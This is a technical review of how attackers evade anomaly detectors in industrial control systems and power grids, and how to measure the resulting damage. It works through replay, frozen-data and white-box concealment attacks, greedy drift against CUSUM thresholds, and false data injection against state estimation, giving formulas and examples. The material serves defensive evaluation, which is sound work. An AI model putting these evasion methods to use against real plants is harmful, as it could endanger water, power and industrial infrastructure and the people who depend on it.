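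Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the attacker knows about the medical prediction network. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's parameters and uses its gradient, which shows how the prediction error changes as each input changes. The attacker is unaware of the detector in both settings, so the 3.93% result belongs in the first row of the table of knowledge levels. A threat model for a system like this needs separate entries for what the attacker knows about the prediction network and about the detector.

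Even an attacker who ignores the detector can erase ROAST's gain in recall. In a wider comparison with five detectors, ROAST's average recall was 0.62 against an attack that follows the network's gradient in ten small steps instead of one large one. Detectors trained on data from all patients, also with simulated attacks mixed in, averaged 0.65. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who balanced causing a wrong prediction against keeping the detector's score low could reduce recall further, but leave that test to future work.

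### BARS: a stated limit and its reason

*BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) limits its attacker in a similar way and calls the setting "non-adaptive" in its threat model. BARS chooses which measurements of network traffic a classifier should use, and is not itself an anomaly detector. The classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. The attacker uses known kinds of attack and widely available tools, and has no access to the training data, the classifier's parameters or the list of chosen measurements. On one public dataset, with 20 measurements, BARS lowered the false-alarm rate to 32.2%, from 38.0% with the method it refines. On another, the rate rose slightly, from 2.4% to 2.6%.

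They justify this on the grounds that most malicious traffic observed in practice belongs to known families. That is a fair reason for a tool meant to spare analysts false alarms, and readers can tell which claims the results support. It is a weaker reason to trust the system against a determined intruder. Traffic that evades detection is less likely to be observed, so counts of observed attacks tend to understate it, and a rare attack may still do the most damage.

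Ahmad and Ahmed also argue that an adaptive attacker would have to compromise the model or probe it, and that probing is detectable. But an attacker could also use a surrogate. BARS ranks each measurement by how far its average in attack traffic lies from its average in normal traffic, so an attacker with a public dataset could compute their own ranking. How closely it would match the ranking at a particular site is unknown. Ahmad and Ahmed's stronger argument is that some attacks cannot look normal whatever the attacker knows. For example, a flood of traffic has to be large to overwhelm a server.

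### Disguises that need no knowledge

Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, asked how well an attacker can evade detection without knowing anything about the detector or the physics of the plant. "Model-free" detectors learn from recorded data and don't use equations describing the process. The attacker can intercept, alter and block the data going to the detector.

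The study begins with a standard description of a physical system, shown here without its noise terms:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ

Here xₖ is the state of the plant at moment k (such as the water in each tank), uₖ the commands to pumps and valves, and yₖ the sensor readings. A, B, C and D are fixed by the plant. The second equation relates the readings taken at one moment to each other, a property Erba and Tippenhauer call spatial consistency. The first relates the plant's state at each moment to its state at the next, which gives temporal consistency. Statistical consistency means that each sensor's readings keep their usual average and spread.

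They then chose three attacks, each of which breaks one kind of consistency:

- Partial replay sends old normal readings on some channels only, so the channels no longer agree (spatial).
- Shuffled replay sends old normal readings on all channels but in random order. Each moment is plausible and the sequence is impossible (temporal).
- Frozen data blocks updates, so that the detector keeps using the last values it received. The readings stop varying (statistical). The attacker doesn't even need to read or forge a value.

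If an attack succeeds, the detector was not checking the kind of consistency that the attack breaks. An ordinary replay of every channel breaks none of the three kinds, so these attacks are better seen as diagnostic tests than as the hardest attacks to detect.

The six detectors date from 2019 or earlier. An autoregressive model predicts one sensor from its own last 20 readings and accumulates the residuals. PASAD compares recent stretches of one sensor's readings with a cluster of normal stretches. SFIG extracts rules from normal data, of the form "if A holds, then B holds". The other three are autoencoders: a fully connected one like that attacked by Erba and colleagues, a recurrent one (LSTM) and a convolutional one (CNN). Erba gives the recall figures on BATADAL, where all six had false-alarm rates of 1% to 2% before concealment:

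| Detector | No concealment | Shuffled replay | Frozen data | Learned attack | Consistency it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.07 | Temporal |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.24 | Statistical |
| SFIG | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 | Temporal, in part |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | Spatial |
| Autoencoder, LSTM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.12 | Spatial and temporal |
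| Autoencoder, CNN | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | Spatial |

No detector checks all three. Freezing the data defeats five of the six because of how they work. The autoregressive model, for example, soon predicts the frozen value perfectly, so its residuals fall to zero. Many of SFIG's rules apply when something changes, and frozen data doesn't change. PASAD is the exception. It detects frozen data better than it detects the original anomalies, because a flat line lies far from its cluster. It misses shuffled data because it measures distance from an average, which shuffling barely changes.

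The last column is a generous summary. It lists SFIG and the LSTM as checking temporal consistency, although shuffling cut SFIG's recall by two thirds and the LSTM's by about two fifths. The autoencoders are labeled "spatial" because partial replay on BATADAL mostly set off more alarms, but on WADI, replaying only three channels lowered the fully connected autoencoder's recall. The autoregressive model and PASAD each monitored a single pressure sensor, so partial replay doesn't apply to them, and both performed poorly even when no one altered their input.

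A detector's design is an unreliable guide to what it checks. An early version of *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) classified PASAD, from its description, as fully checking temporal consistency and partly checking statistical properties. Later tests showed the reverse, because shuffling the readings defeated PASAD and freezing them did not. The LSTM and the CNN both receive the last two sets of readings, but only the LSTM caught much of the shuffled data. The early version also points out that people could detect such forgeries, and someone watching a trend display would easily notice a flat line.

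The learned attack from the earlier tests on water networks is close to a surrogate attack. It was designed against neural networks, but it also reduced the recall of the autoregressive model and SFIG to almost zero, while PASAD's recall didn't change. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is running therefore has a good chance of evading it with this attack, but can't rely on doing so.

Erba and Tippenhauer then built a detector that checks all three kinds of consistency by combining a linear model of the plant with a test for readings that vary too little. It flagged every moment of the frozen and shuffled data and 96% of the moments under the learned attack, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 3%. They excluded white-box attackers from the evaluation, arguing that detailed knowledge is hard to obtain and that no defence fully stops an attacker who has it.

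### Full knowledge of the detector

Erba and Tippenhauer (2023), in *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. Earlier white-box attacks in this field had mostly targeted neural networks, where the attacker can follow the gradient of the score. Erba and Tippenhauer extended white-box attacks to five detectors of other kinds on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed.

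For a detector that predicts a value o and receives a reading x, the loss can be written as ½(x − o)². Its gradient is x − o, so the attacker moves the reading towards the prediction in small steps until the alarm stops. In the simplest case one step is enough, and the attacker reports the value the detector predicted. The attacker can change only the newest reading, since the detector has already received the earlier ones.

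SFIG has no gradient for the attacker to follow, so the attacker finds the rule that the readings break and changes those readings. If a rule requires flow above 4 whenever a valve is open, and the valve is open with a flow of 1, the attacker reports a flow above 4. For rules based on statistical patterns, the attacker moves the reading step by step towards a value that satisfies the rule.

The recall figures below, again from Erba, compare these attacks with an ordinary replay of all channels. The last two columns give the average number of inputs the attacker changed at each moment.

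| Detector | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Inputs changed, replay | Inputs changed, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Linear plant model | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 21.4 of 25 | 2.9 of 25 |
| Support vector machine | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 of 6 | 6.0 of 6 |
| PASAD | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| SFIG | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.4 of 51 | 2.8 of 51 |

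Replay had already reduced recall to 0.10 or less on every detector, so knowledge of the detector could reduce it only slightly further. The main benefit of that knowledge was that the attacker could change fewer inputs. Against the linear plant model, the white-box attacker changed three tank levels, while replay changed about 21 inputs. Against SFIG, the white-box attacker changed about 3 inputs and replay about 28. This reduction matters more than the small differences in recall because intruders often control only some of the channels.

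Erba concludes that controlling about three channels is enough against both the linear model and SFIG. This is right for the linear model, because the attack always uses the same three tank levels. Against SFIG, the attack uses an average of 2.8 channels at any moment and a maximum of 7, and different rules involve different sensors, so an attacker confined to three particular channels might do much worse.

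An attacker who knows the detector can also avoid disguises that make the attack easier to detect. On SWaT, shuffled replay raised the autoregressive model's recall from 0.29 to 0.70 and the linear model's from 0.69 to 1.00. On average, the attacks took at most about 0.36 seconds per reading, which is fast enough for live use on a testbed that delivers one reading a second. However, two of the detectors were poor to begin with, as the autoregressive model flagged 13% of normal moments and PASAD flagged 9%.

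### How much to rely on secrecy

A safety claim should not rest entirely on keeping the detector secret. An attacker who can write every channel can replay earlier readings, and secrecy does not protect against that. An attacker who can write fewer channels gains more from knowing how the detector works, but may already be able to find out. The code for PASAD and the fully connected autoencoder is public, and an attacker who guesses which product the site uses can train a copy on intercepted data. Only the site's own parameters and threshold remain secret, and a vendor or former employee may have those.

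A white-box result is an upper bound on the harm, not a forecast, because it assumes an attacker who can follow the detector's internal values second by second and write to whichever channels the calculation selects. Few intruders could do this. The bound is also too low if another attack does more harm. Against the linear plant model, for example, replay hid more than the white-box attack did. The bound should therefore come from the attack that lowers recall the most, at any level of knowledge, within the access that the threat model allows.

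Testing the detector on the same channels against attackers who know how it works and attackers who don't shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If an uninformed attacker needs to control 28 channels to evade detection and an informed one needs only 3, a site that relies on that difference has to guard the detector's rules and threshold as carefully as it guards the channels.

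## Deciding what the attacker wants and measuring the damage

Most of the attackers described so far wanted to hide something already happening, and recall measures how well they succeed. It is a poor measure for other aims. An attacker who slowly pushes a tank towards overflow may never trigger the detector. Recall may also stay the same when an attacker sets off false alarms until operators ignore the alarms. People call several of these aims "evasion", so a threat model needs to specify the aim before anyone chooses a measure.

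### Goals and the measures that fit them

| Goal | Example at the pumping station | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an event under way | Forge flow and pressure during a burst | Recall during the event, delay before the first alarm, number of channels altered |
| Cause a wrong decision | Report a healthy pressure so that a maintenance program postpones a repair | Share of cases where the decision becomes wrong and no alarm sounds |
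| Drift to an unsafe state | Report the pressure slightly too low, so that the PLC keeps raising the real pressure | Largest undetected deviation in a fixed time, set against the expected time between false alarms |
| Flood the operators | Make the pressure reading jump many times an hour | Alarms the attacker can cause, compared with alarms the operators can check |

A burst is a real anomaly with a start and an end, so recall has a clear meaning when an attacker hides one. But recall doesn't measure when the alarms occur. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 4 of the 100 moments of a concealed burst. Those four alarms might let the crew close a valve if they came in the first minutes, but they would be no use in the last. The number of channels the attacker alters also matters. Ennaji and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a neural network monitoring SWaT. It hid real attacks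 by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors.

To measure wrong decisions, Chebolu and colleagues count a failure only when a correct prediction becomes falsely reassuring, for example by rating a degraded cooler as fully efficient, and the detector raises no alarm. Measuring only one of these can be misleading. On the hydraulic recordings, changes computed only to shift the prediction caused the most falsely reassuring errors, but they set off the alarm in at least 94.8% of cases. Changes computed only to avoid the detector set it off in a median of 36.5% of cases, but caused falsely reassuring errors in 5.1% to 7.3%. Changes that took both goals into account caused these errors in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases. On four of five splits of the data, they also caused more errors without an alarm than changes computed only to avoid the detector.

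An attacker may want to flood operators with alarms rather than avoid detection. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* separates a "stealth" adversary, who avoids detection until the damage is complete, from a "nuisance" adversary, who raises alarms until administrators ignore or disable them, perhaps in preparation for another attack. This is an old problem in network security. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) recounts an FBI warning in March 2001 about Stick, a program that automated such floods. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes how they leave analysts unable to tell real attacks from false ones.

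Those floods targeted detectors that match traffic against known attack patterns, so the attacker had to imitate an attack. To set off an anomaly detector, the attacker only needs unusual data. At the pumping station, an attacker who controls only the pressure channel can't hide the burst, but can set off the alarm at any time by adding 5 units to a normal reading. If the attacker causes 400 alarms a day and the crew can check only 20, picked at random, a genuine alarm has about a 5% chance of being checked, even if the detector's recall is perfect.

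### An attacker whom the detector never catches

Slow drift needs its own measure. The standard reference is *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016), a study of industrial plants. Its detectors are outdated, but its reasoning about thresholds still applies.

Urbina and colleagues began with some attacks that were easy to catch. In the SWaT testbed, a PLC switches on an acid pump when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and switches it off when the pH falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. They first made the pH sensor report a high value, which kept the pump running. A test applied to each residual separately caught this attack, and so did a test that accumulated residuals over time. They then made the pump keep running after commands to switch off, while reporting that it was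 off. Only the accumulating test caught that attack. It also caught several random attacks, giving it a detection rate of 100%.

This figure depends entirely on who designs the attacks. Urbina and colleagues next assume a white-box attacker who always keeps the score below the threshold, so every detector has a detection rate of 0% by definition.

An ROC curve does not help either. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, using the same attacks at every threshold. An adaptive attacker prepares a new attack for each threshold, so the curve becomes a flat line at zero for good and bad detectors alike.

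The attacker does pay a price for staying undetected, because the false readings have to stay close to what the model predicts. A good detector leaves little room for damage. Urbina and colleagues therefore compare two quantities:

- Damage: the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause in the variable of interest, per unit of time.
- Usability: the expected time between false alarms. To estimate it, they run the detector on normal data for a time T and divide T by the number of false alarms.

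The damage a detector allows and the expected time between false alarms both rise with the threshold, so each detector gives a curve. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same expected time between false alarms. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016), a longer report by the same group, explains that both quantities are necessary because a detector could avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or catch every attack by raising one at every step.

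They prefer the time between false alarms to the false-alarm rate partly because some tests may wait for more readings before deciding. The number of false alarms per hour at a given rate then depends on how often the test decides. Operators can also judge "one false alarm every hour" more easily than a probability.

The deviation can be the difference between a true and a reported reading, but Urbina and colleagues encourage designers to substitute whatever measure of damage matters at their site, such as spoiled product or the total deviation over the whole attack. Designers have to fix the attack's duration in advance because, according to the longer report, an attacker with infinite time might increase the deviation without limit.

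### The greedy attack on two kinds of test

Urbina and colleagues use a "greedy" attack, which at every step takes the largest deviation that causes no alarm, without planning ahead. The size of that deviation depends on the test.

A single-residual test, which they call "stateless", judges each reading by itself. If y is the reported value and ŷ the predicted one, the residual is r = y − ŷ, and the alarm sounds when |r| exceeds the threshold τ. The attacker's best reading at every step is therefore

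y = ŷ + τ or y = ŷ − τ

depending on which direction does harm. The test keeps no record of earlier residuals, so the attacker can repeat this indefinitely.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the residuals and subtracts a small allowance δ at each step:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The sum S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds τ. The designer sets δ slightly above the usual size of the residuals, so S stays near zero in normal operation. A persistent deviation larger than δ makes S grow until the alarm sounds.

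To avoid the alarm, the attacker must keep Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ no larger than τ. The largest residual allowed is therefore

|rₖ| = τ + δ − Sₖ

S starts at zero, so the attacker can make one jump of τ + δ, which raises S to τ. After that, the attacker can add at most δ per step without triggering an alarm.

These deviations add up if the model predicts each reading from the last one reported. Suppose a detector predicts a tank's level by adding the known net inflow to the last reported level. An attacker who reports a level 1 cm too low also lowers the next prediction by 1 cm, so the next report can be 2 cm too low. After n steps, the total deviation is nτ for the single-residual test and τ + nδ for CUSUM.

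This invented example ignores sensor noise. The single-residual test has a threshold of 0.01 m, and CUSUM has τ = 0.05 m and δ = 0.002 m.

| Steps | Deviation, single-residual test | Deviation, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 m | 0.052 m |
| 10 | 0.10 m | 0.07 m |
| 30 | 0.30 m | 0.11 m |
| 100 | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| 125 | 1.25 m | 0.30 m |

CUSUM allows more damage in the first six steps because of the initial jump, and much less afterwards. If the tank overflows once the true level is 0.3 m above the reported one, the attacker needs 30 steps against the single-residual test and 125 against CUSUM. So CUSUM only delays the overflow, by about a minute and a half at one reading per second. That delay helps only if something else, such as an independent float switch, stops the inflow in time.

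The example also shows why a damage figure needs a duration. For CUSUM, the average deviation per step is 0.052 m over one step but 0.0025 m over 100. The example doesn't establish that CUSUM is the better test, because it doesn't include either test's false alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues needed experiments to measure those rates.

### The water tank

In SWaT, the PLC opens a tank's inlet when the sensor reports a level of 0.5 m and closes it at 0.8 m. The tank overflows at 1.1 m. To cause an overflow, the attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the true level. If the true level is at least 0.3 m above the reported level when the sensor reports 0.8 m, the tank has overflowed.

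The detector's model came from the physics of the tank, with a new prediction every second:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

Urbina and colleagues combined this model with a single-residual test and with CUSUM, using an allowance of 0.002. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, at a range of thresholds, and counted false alarms over eight hours without an attack. With the single-residual test, only very small thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, the deviation stayed below 0.3 m unless the threshold was large. A threshold that gave about 170 minutes between false alarms was low enough to prevent spills.

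The 170 minutes is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to only about three false alarms in eight hours. If false alarms occur independently, three in eight hours is consistent with a true average time between false alarms of anywhere from about 55 minutes to 13 hours (a 95% interval). The ranking of the two tests is more reliable, because Urbina and colleagues found the same order in their other experiments.

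The result is also hard to reconcile with the greedy formula. At one reading per second, an allowance of 0.002 m would let the attacker add 4.8 m in 40 minutes, far more than the tank can hold. Either the attacks in the trial were weaker than the formula allows, or the detector's predictions did not follow the false readings as closely as the sum τ + nδ requires. The study does not discuss this discrepancy. The trial therefore shows what 20 particular attacks achieved, so operators who copied its settings could not treat 0.3 m as a guaranteed limit.

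### The pH level

Unlike the tank, the pH of the water has no simple, accurate model, because it responds to the acid pump after a delay and in a highly nonlinear way. Urbina and colleagues used this stage to compare three models fitted to data: a linear one of order 20 and two nonlinear ones of orders 50 and 100, where a higher order means a more complex model. They ran ten undetected greedy attacks on the pH sensor, averaging four minutes each. To compare the models directly, they used a stateful test with a threshold of 0.05.

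The most complex model limited the damage best at every false-alarm setting tested. An attacker would need more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 against that model, but less than three against the linear model. The study gives conflicting results for the model of order 50. One passage reports that the pH stayed above 5 during the four-minute attack with both nonlinear models, but another reports that an attacker could push it below 5 in under three minutes against the order-50 model.

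No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. The comparison covered only thresholds that gave a false alarm about every half a minute to two minutes, which few operators would accept. Thresholds with fewer false alarms would have let the attacker do more damage under all three models. So the experiment is good evidence that a better model limits damage, but it gives little reason to think any of the three would have protected the membranes in practice.

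### A working plant and a simulated power grid

Urbina and colleagues also collected more than 200 GB of network traffic from a large water facility in the United States. They could not attack a working plant, so they inserted false values into the recordings. In ten-minute attacks, CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the single-residual test. They then compared a model that predicts a signal from its own past with one that also uses a closely correlated signal. The second model allowed less deviation, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

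In a simulated power grid, the attacker altered commands to the equipment instead of sensor readings. With a controller that reacts only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from its normal 60 Hz. With a controller that also reacts to the accumulated error, the frequency returned to 60 Hz by the end of the attack, but it could deviate widely before then, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators beyond repair. Someone who measured only the final deviation would conclude that the attack had done no harm. Attacks on the sensors had the same lasting effect under both controllers.

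Recordings from a working plant give the most realistic false alarms, while a simulation is better for measuring damage because it allows attacks that would wreck real equipment. A testbed falls in between, and its safety limits restrict which attacks researchers can try.

### Does this attacker know too much?

The usual objection to white-box attackers is that few real intruders know so much, and it is stronger here. In the power-grid simulation, the attacker even knew how much electricity consumers were about to use, information the controller did not have. A detector may look much worse against such an attacker than it would against a real one.

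Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker is very powerful, but argue that this gives an upper bound on how badly the detector can perform. They expect real attackers to do less damage, especially when they alter commands, because an attacker who can't predict the plant's response exactly has to be cautious. The damage figure is therefore a worst case, like the white-box results on recall.

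The greedy attack may not reach that worst case, though. The longer report says that it did better than the alternatives tested, but that the best attack depends on the process. A slow process may hardly react to a large early jump, and an attacker who planned ahead might save the jump for the end. Urbina and colleagues also point out that some attacks can drive the plant anywhere while the residual stays at zero apart from noise, for example when the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. Neither test limits the damage from such attacks. The next section covers methods for finding them.

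### What later work kept and changed

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of two decades of research, still defines the impact of an attack as the largest loss of performance it can cause while the detector's score stays at or below the threshold. It keeps the all-knowing attacker as a worst-case benchmark and discusses attackers with imperfect knowledge separately. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) starts from the premise that every detector can be evaded, and designs the detector to minimise the damage that undetected attacks do.

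The definition of damage has broadened. Anand and colleagues give the example of seven connected water tanks where the operator monitors the level of tank 1 but cares about the level of tank 6. An attack on the pump commands badly disturbs tank 6 while the score from tank 1 stays below the threshold. The deviation of the monitored reading would be a poor measure of this harm.

Other researchers compute all the states that the plant could reach without an alarm, and measure the damage by either the size of that set or its distance from dangerous states. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) counts an attack as stealthy only if the plant can reach a critical state without an alarm. For the SWaT tank, this would replace a figure in metres per second with a yes or no answer to whether the level can reach 1.1 m without an alarm.

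Anand and colleagues also review a second kind of measure, the fewest channels an attacker must alter to stay undetected. They treat it as a rough guide to likelihood, since an attack that needs fewer channels is easier to carry out. In their example of a small power network, this number ranges from 2 for one generator to 6 for another. A site could use the first measure to estimate how severe an attack would be and the second to estimate how hard it would be to carry out.

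Anand and colleagues find no general rule for choosing the duration, and the methods that avoid the choice by considering infinite time must assume that the plant and its sensors have no noise. At a real site, a sensible duration is the longest time that could pass before someone checks the process by other means. If a worker reads a gauge on the tank every four hours, the relevant damage is what an attacker can do in four hours.

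Another change is in what "undetected" means. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that an attacker who never sets off an alarm also stops the usual false ones. The lack of alarms might reveal the attack, but only if it lasts long enough. If false alarms are independent and occur every 170 minutes on average, about 79% of normal 40-minute periods contain none, so a lack of alarms during one of the tank attacks would not reveal it. A whole day without an alarm would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 days.

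A "hidden" attack avoids this by setting off alarms at the normal rate. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes this as a more realistic picture of an advanced attacker, who needs to stay unnoticed only until the damage is done. Hidden attacks also weaken the limits derived above, because a single-residual test places no limit on the size of a deviation at a step where the attacker accepts an alarm. The attacker could cause a jump of 0.3 m and set off only one alarm, which the operators might dismiss as false. Anyone who tests against hidden attacks should therefore record how large the deviations are at the steps that cause alarms.

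Detection rates are still useful alongside the damage measure, because detectors that limit the worst undetected attack about equally well can differ in which attacks they catch. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) compared three standard tests, including CUSUM, with dynamic watermarking, which adds a small secret signal to the control commands and checks whether the measurements respond as expected. The paper measured damage by how far an attacker could distort the controller's estimate of the system's state without raising an alarm. At comparable false-alarm rates, watermarking limited this distortion about as well as the other tests did, but in simulation and on a Segway robot it consistently caught attacks that they missed.

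A detection rate is still misleading on its own. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) presents a detector that caught 83.3% (five of six) of SWaT's "stealthy" attacks, which change sensor values slowly. That figure doesn't show how far an attacker could push the values after adjusting the rate of change to this detector's threshold. In another field, *Securing Platooning Vehicles* demonstrates slow, persistent single-sensor attacks that get past SAVIOR, a physics-based detector for autonomous vehicles.

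The greedy formula requires a simple test, which many learned detectors don't have. *Baiting AI* (2026) instead trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program earns a reward for driving the plant into states that undermine it without triggering the detector. This attack has the same goal as the greedy one but doesn't need a formula for the largest safe step. The damage it causes is a minimum estimate, since a better-trained attacker might cause more.

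## Finding changes that the detector cannot see

Slow drift works because each false reading keeps the residual just under the threshold, so a lower threshold forces the attacker to make smaller changes. Some changes, however, add nothing to the residual, so no threshold catches them, and they can be large from the start. They exist because a detector checks only certain relationships between readings, and the readings can change without breaking any of them. For a simple detector, a defender can calculate every such change in advance.

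### How a control centre estimates the state of a grid

The standard example comes from power grids. Operators in a control centre cannot measure everything they need to know, so they calculate the state of the grid from meter readings, a procedure called state estimation. In the simplest model, the state is the set of voltage angles at the grid's junctions, or buses, and the differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. Operators use the estimate to decide, for example, whether to raise a generator's output.

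The model is

z = Hx + e

where z holds the m meter readings, x the n unknown state variables, and e the measurement errors. The matrix H gives the reading that each meter should show for any state, and engineers derive it from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The estimate x̂ is the state that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that gives accurate meters more weight than noisy ones. The residual is z − Hx̂, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual's length (norm) exceeds a threshold. The residual and threshold play the same roles as in the detectors described so far, although this detector is not learned.

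### Why the residual stays the same

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can shift the estimate without affecting this test. The attacker adds a vector a to the readings, so the control centre receives z + a. Suppose that a = Hc for some vector c, which means that a is exactly the change in readings that a real change c in the state would cause. The new estimate is

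(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings caused no alarm, the forged ones don't either. The proof holds for c of any size and for every test that uses only the residual. The attacker needs to know H but not the weights or the threshold.

### An example with three meters

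Suppose two lines feed a substation. One meter measures the flow on the first line, another the flow on the second, and a third the total. There are two unknown flows and three measurements, so n = 2 and m = 3, and the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The meters are equally accurate and, for simplicity, free of noise.

| Readings | Altered meters | Estimated flows | Residual | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
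| 10, 5, 15 | None | 10 and 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 12, 5, 17 | First flow and total | 12 and 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 12, 5, 15 | First flow | 11.33 and 4.33 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67 | 1.15 |

In the second row, the attacker uses c = (2, 0), so a = (2, 0, 2). The control centre believes that the first line carries 12 units, and the data are consistent with this. In the third row, the flows no longer add up to the total. The estimate spreads the discrepancy of 2 evenly over the three meters, which gives a norm of 2/√3, or about 1.15.

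The test checks only one relationship, that the two flows add up to the total. Any pair of meters is enough to preserve it:

- With the first flow and the total, the attacker adds the same amount to both.
- With the second flow and the total, the same method works.
- With the two flows, the attacker adds an amount to one and subtracts it from the other.

An attacker must alter at least two of the three meters to make a change that the detector cannot see. Trusting any two meters therefore rules out every such change, because their genuine readings determine what the third must be. Trusting only one leaves the attacker two meters to alter together.

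### Which meters to protect

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who can change more than m − n meters can always find an invisible change. The residual contains m − n independent checks, and an attacker who can adjust more readings than there are checks can alter the data and still satisfy every check. In the example there is one check, so two meters are enough. A defender who wants to rule out invisible changes must therefore protect at least n meters, whether with locks, authentication or separate wiring.

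Protecting n meters may not be enough, because it matters which ones are protected. Suppose the substation installs a second meter on the first line and protects both meters there. It now has two protected meters for two unknowns, but the attacker can still add 2 to the second flow and to the total. Protected readings cannot change, so an invisible change must satisfy H_P c = 0, where H_P contains the rows of H for the protected meters. If H_P has rank n, meaning that the protected meters alone could determine the whole state, only c = 0 satisfies this. A defender can therefore protect n meters from which the control centre could still estimate the state if all the others failed.

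The same calculation works for the pumping station. Its model reconstructs each reading as the average of the other two, so adding the same amount to all three leaves every residual unchanged. An attacker could report readings of 50, 52 and 51 as 30, 32 and 31, and the error would remain 1.5. Protecting any one sensor prevents this attack.

It would not stop the attacker from hiding the burst, however, because forged flow and pressure readings can still match the genuine current. The guarantee for a protected set assumes that the protected readings determine everything the operator needs to know. That assumption fails at the pumping station, because the current alone doesn't show whether the pipe is intact.

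### What the attack takes on a larger grid

On a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually inject a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 meters. Ten are enough because each voltage angle affects only nearby meters, so most entries of H are zero. An attacker with no particular target could find an invisible change to at most four meters in about 110 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

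Liu and colleagues describe several practical obstacles to the attack. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in protected substations. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. These obstacles make the attack less likely to succeed, but a better detection threshold would not stop it.

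### A margin for learned detectors

A learned detector has no matrix H that an engineer can write down, and its owner often cares more about a later decision than about the state. Chebolu and colleagues adapted the idea to this case by defining the visibility margin, which measures how much an attacker must disturb the residual to cause one unit of harm.

The calculation starts from a normal operating point and a set of channels that the attacker controls. The attacker's small changes form a vector b, such as a gain and a bias for each channel. A matrix J records how much each residual moves for each small change, and a vector u records how far a downstream prediction moves in the harmful direction. The residual then changes by Jb and the harm is uᵀb. With the residuals scaled by their normal noise, the margin is

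Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ for which uᵀb = 1

If some b causes harm while Jb = 0, the margin is zero and the detector is blind "to first order", meaning for changes so small that curvature doesn't matter. Otherwise, with A = JᵀJ, the margin has a closed form:

Γ² = 1 / (uᵀA⁻¹u)

If A has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces A⁻¹. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives 1 = (uᵀb)² ≤ (uᵀA⁻¹u)(bᵀAb), where bᵀAb is ‖Jb‖². The two sides are equal when b = A⁻¹u / (uᵀA⁻¹u), so this b is the least visible attack.

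Two tasks can be equally sensitive to the attacker's changes and still have very different margins. Suppose the attacker has two controls, and one unit of the first moves the residual by 1 while one unit of the second moves it by only 0.01. Task 1 depends only on the first control and task 2 only on the second, with the same strength, so u is (1, 0) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2. Both gradients have length 1, but the margins are 1 and 0.01. The attacker can therefore do the same harm to task 2 while moving the residual only a hundredth as far.

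The three meters show the same dependence on the task. Here the harm is an error in one of the estimated flows:

| Meters the attacker can change | Margin for first flow | Margin for second flow |
|---|---|---|
| First flow | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| First flow and total | 0 | 1.73 |
| Second flow and total | 1.73 | 0 |
| Both flows | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who controls the first flow meter and the total meter can falsify the first flow without leaving a residual, but any change they make to the estimate of the second flow leaves one. Someone who relied only on the second estimate would therefore have little reason to worry about an attack on these two meters.

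### The hydraulic test rig

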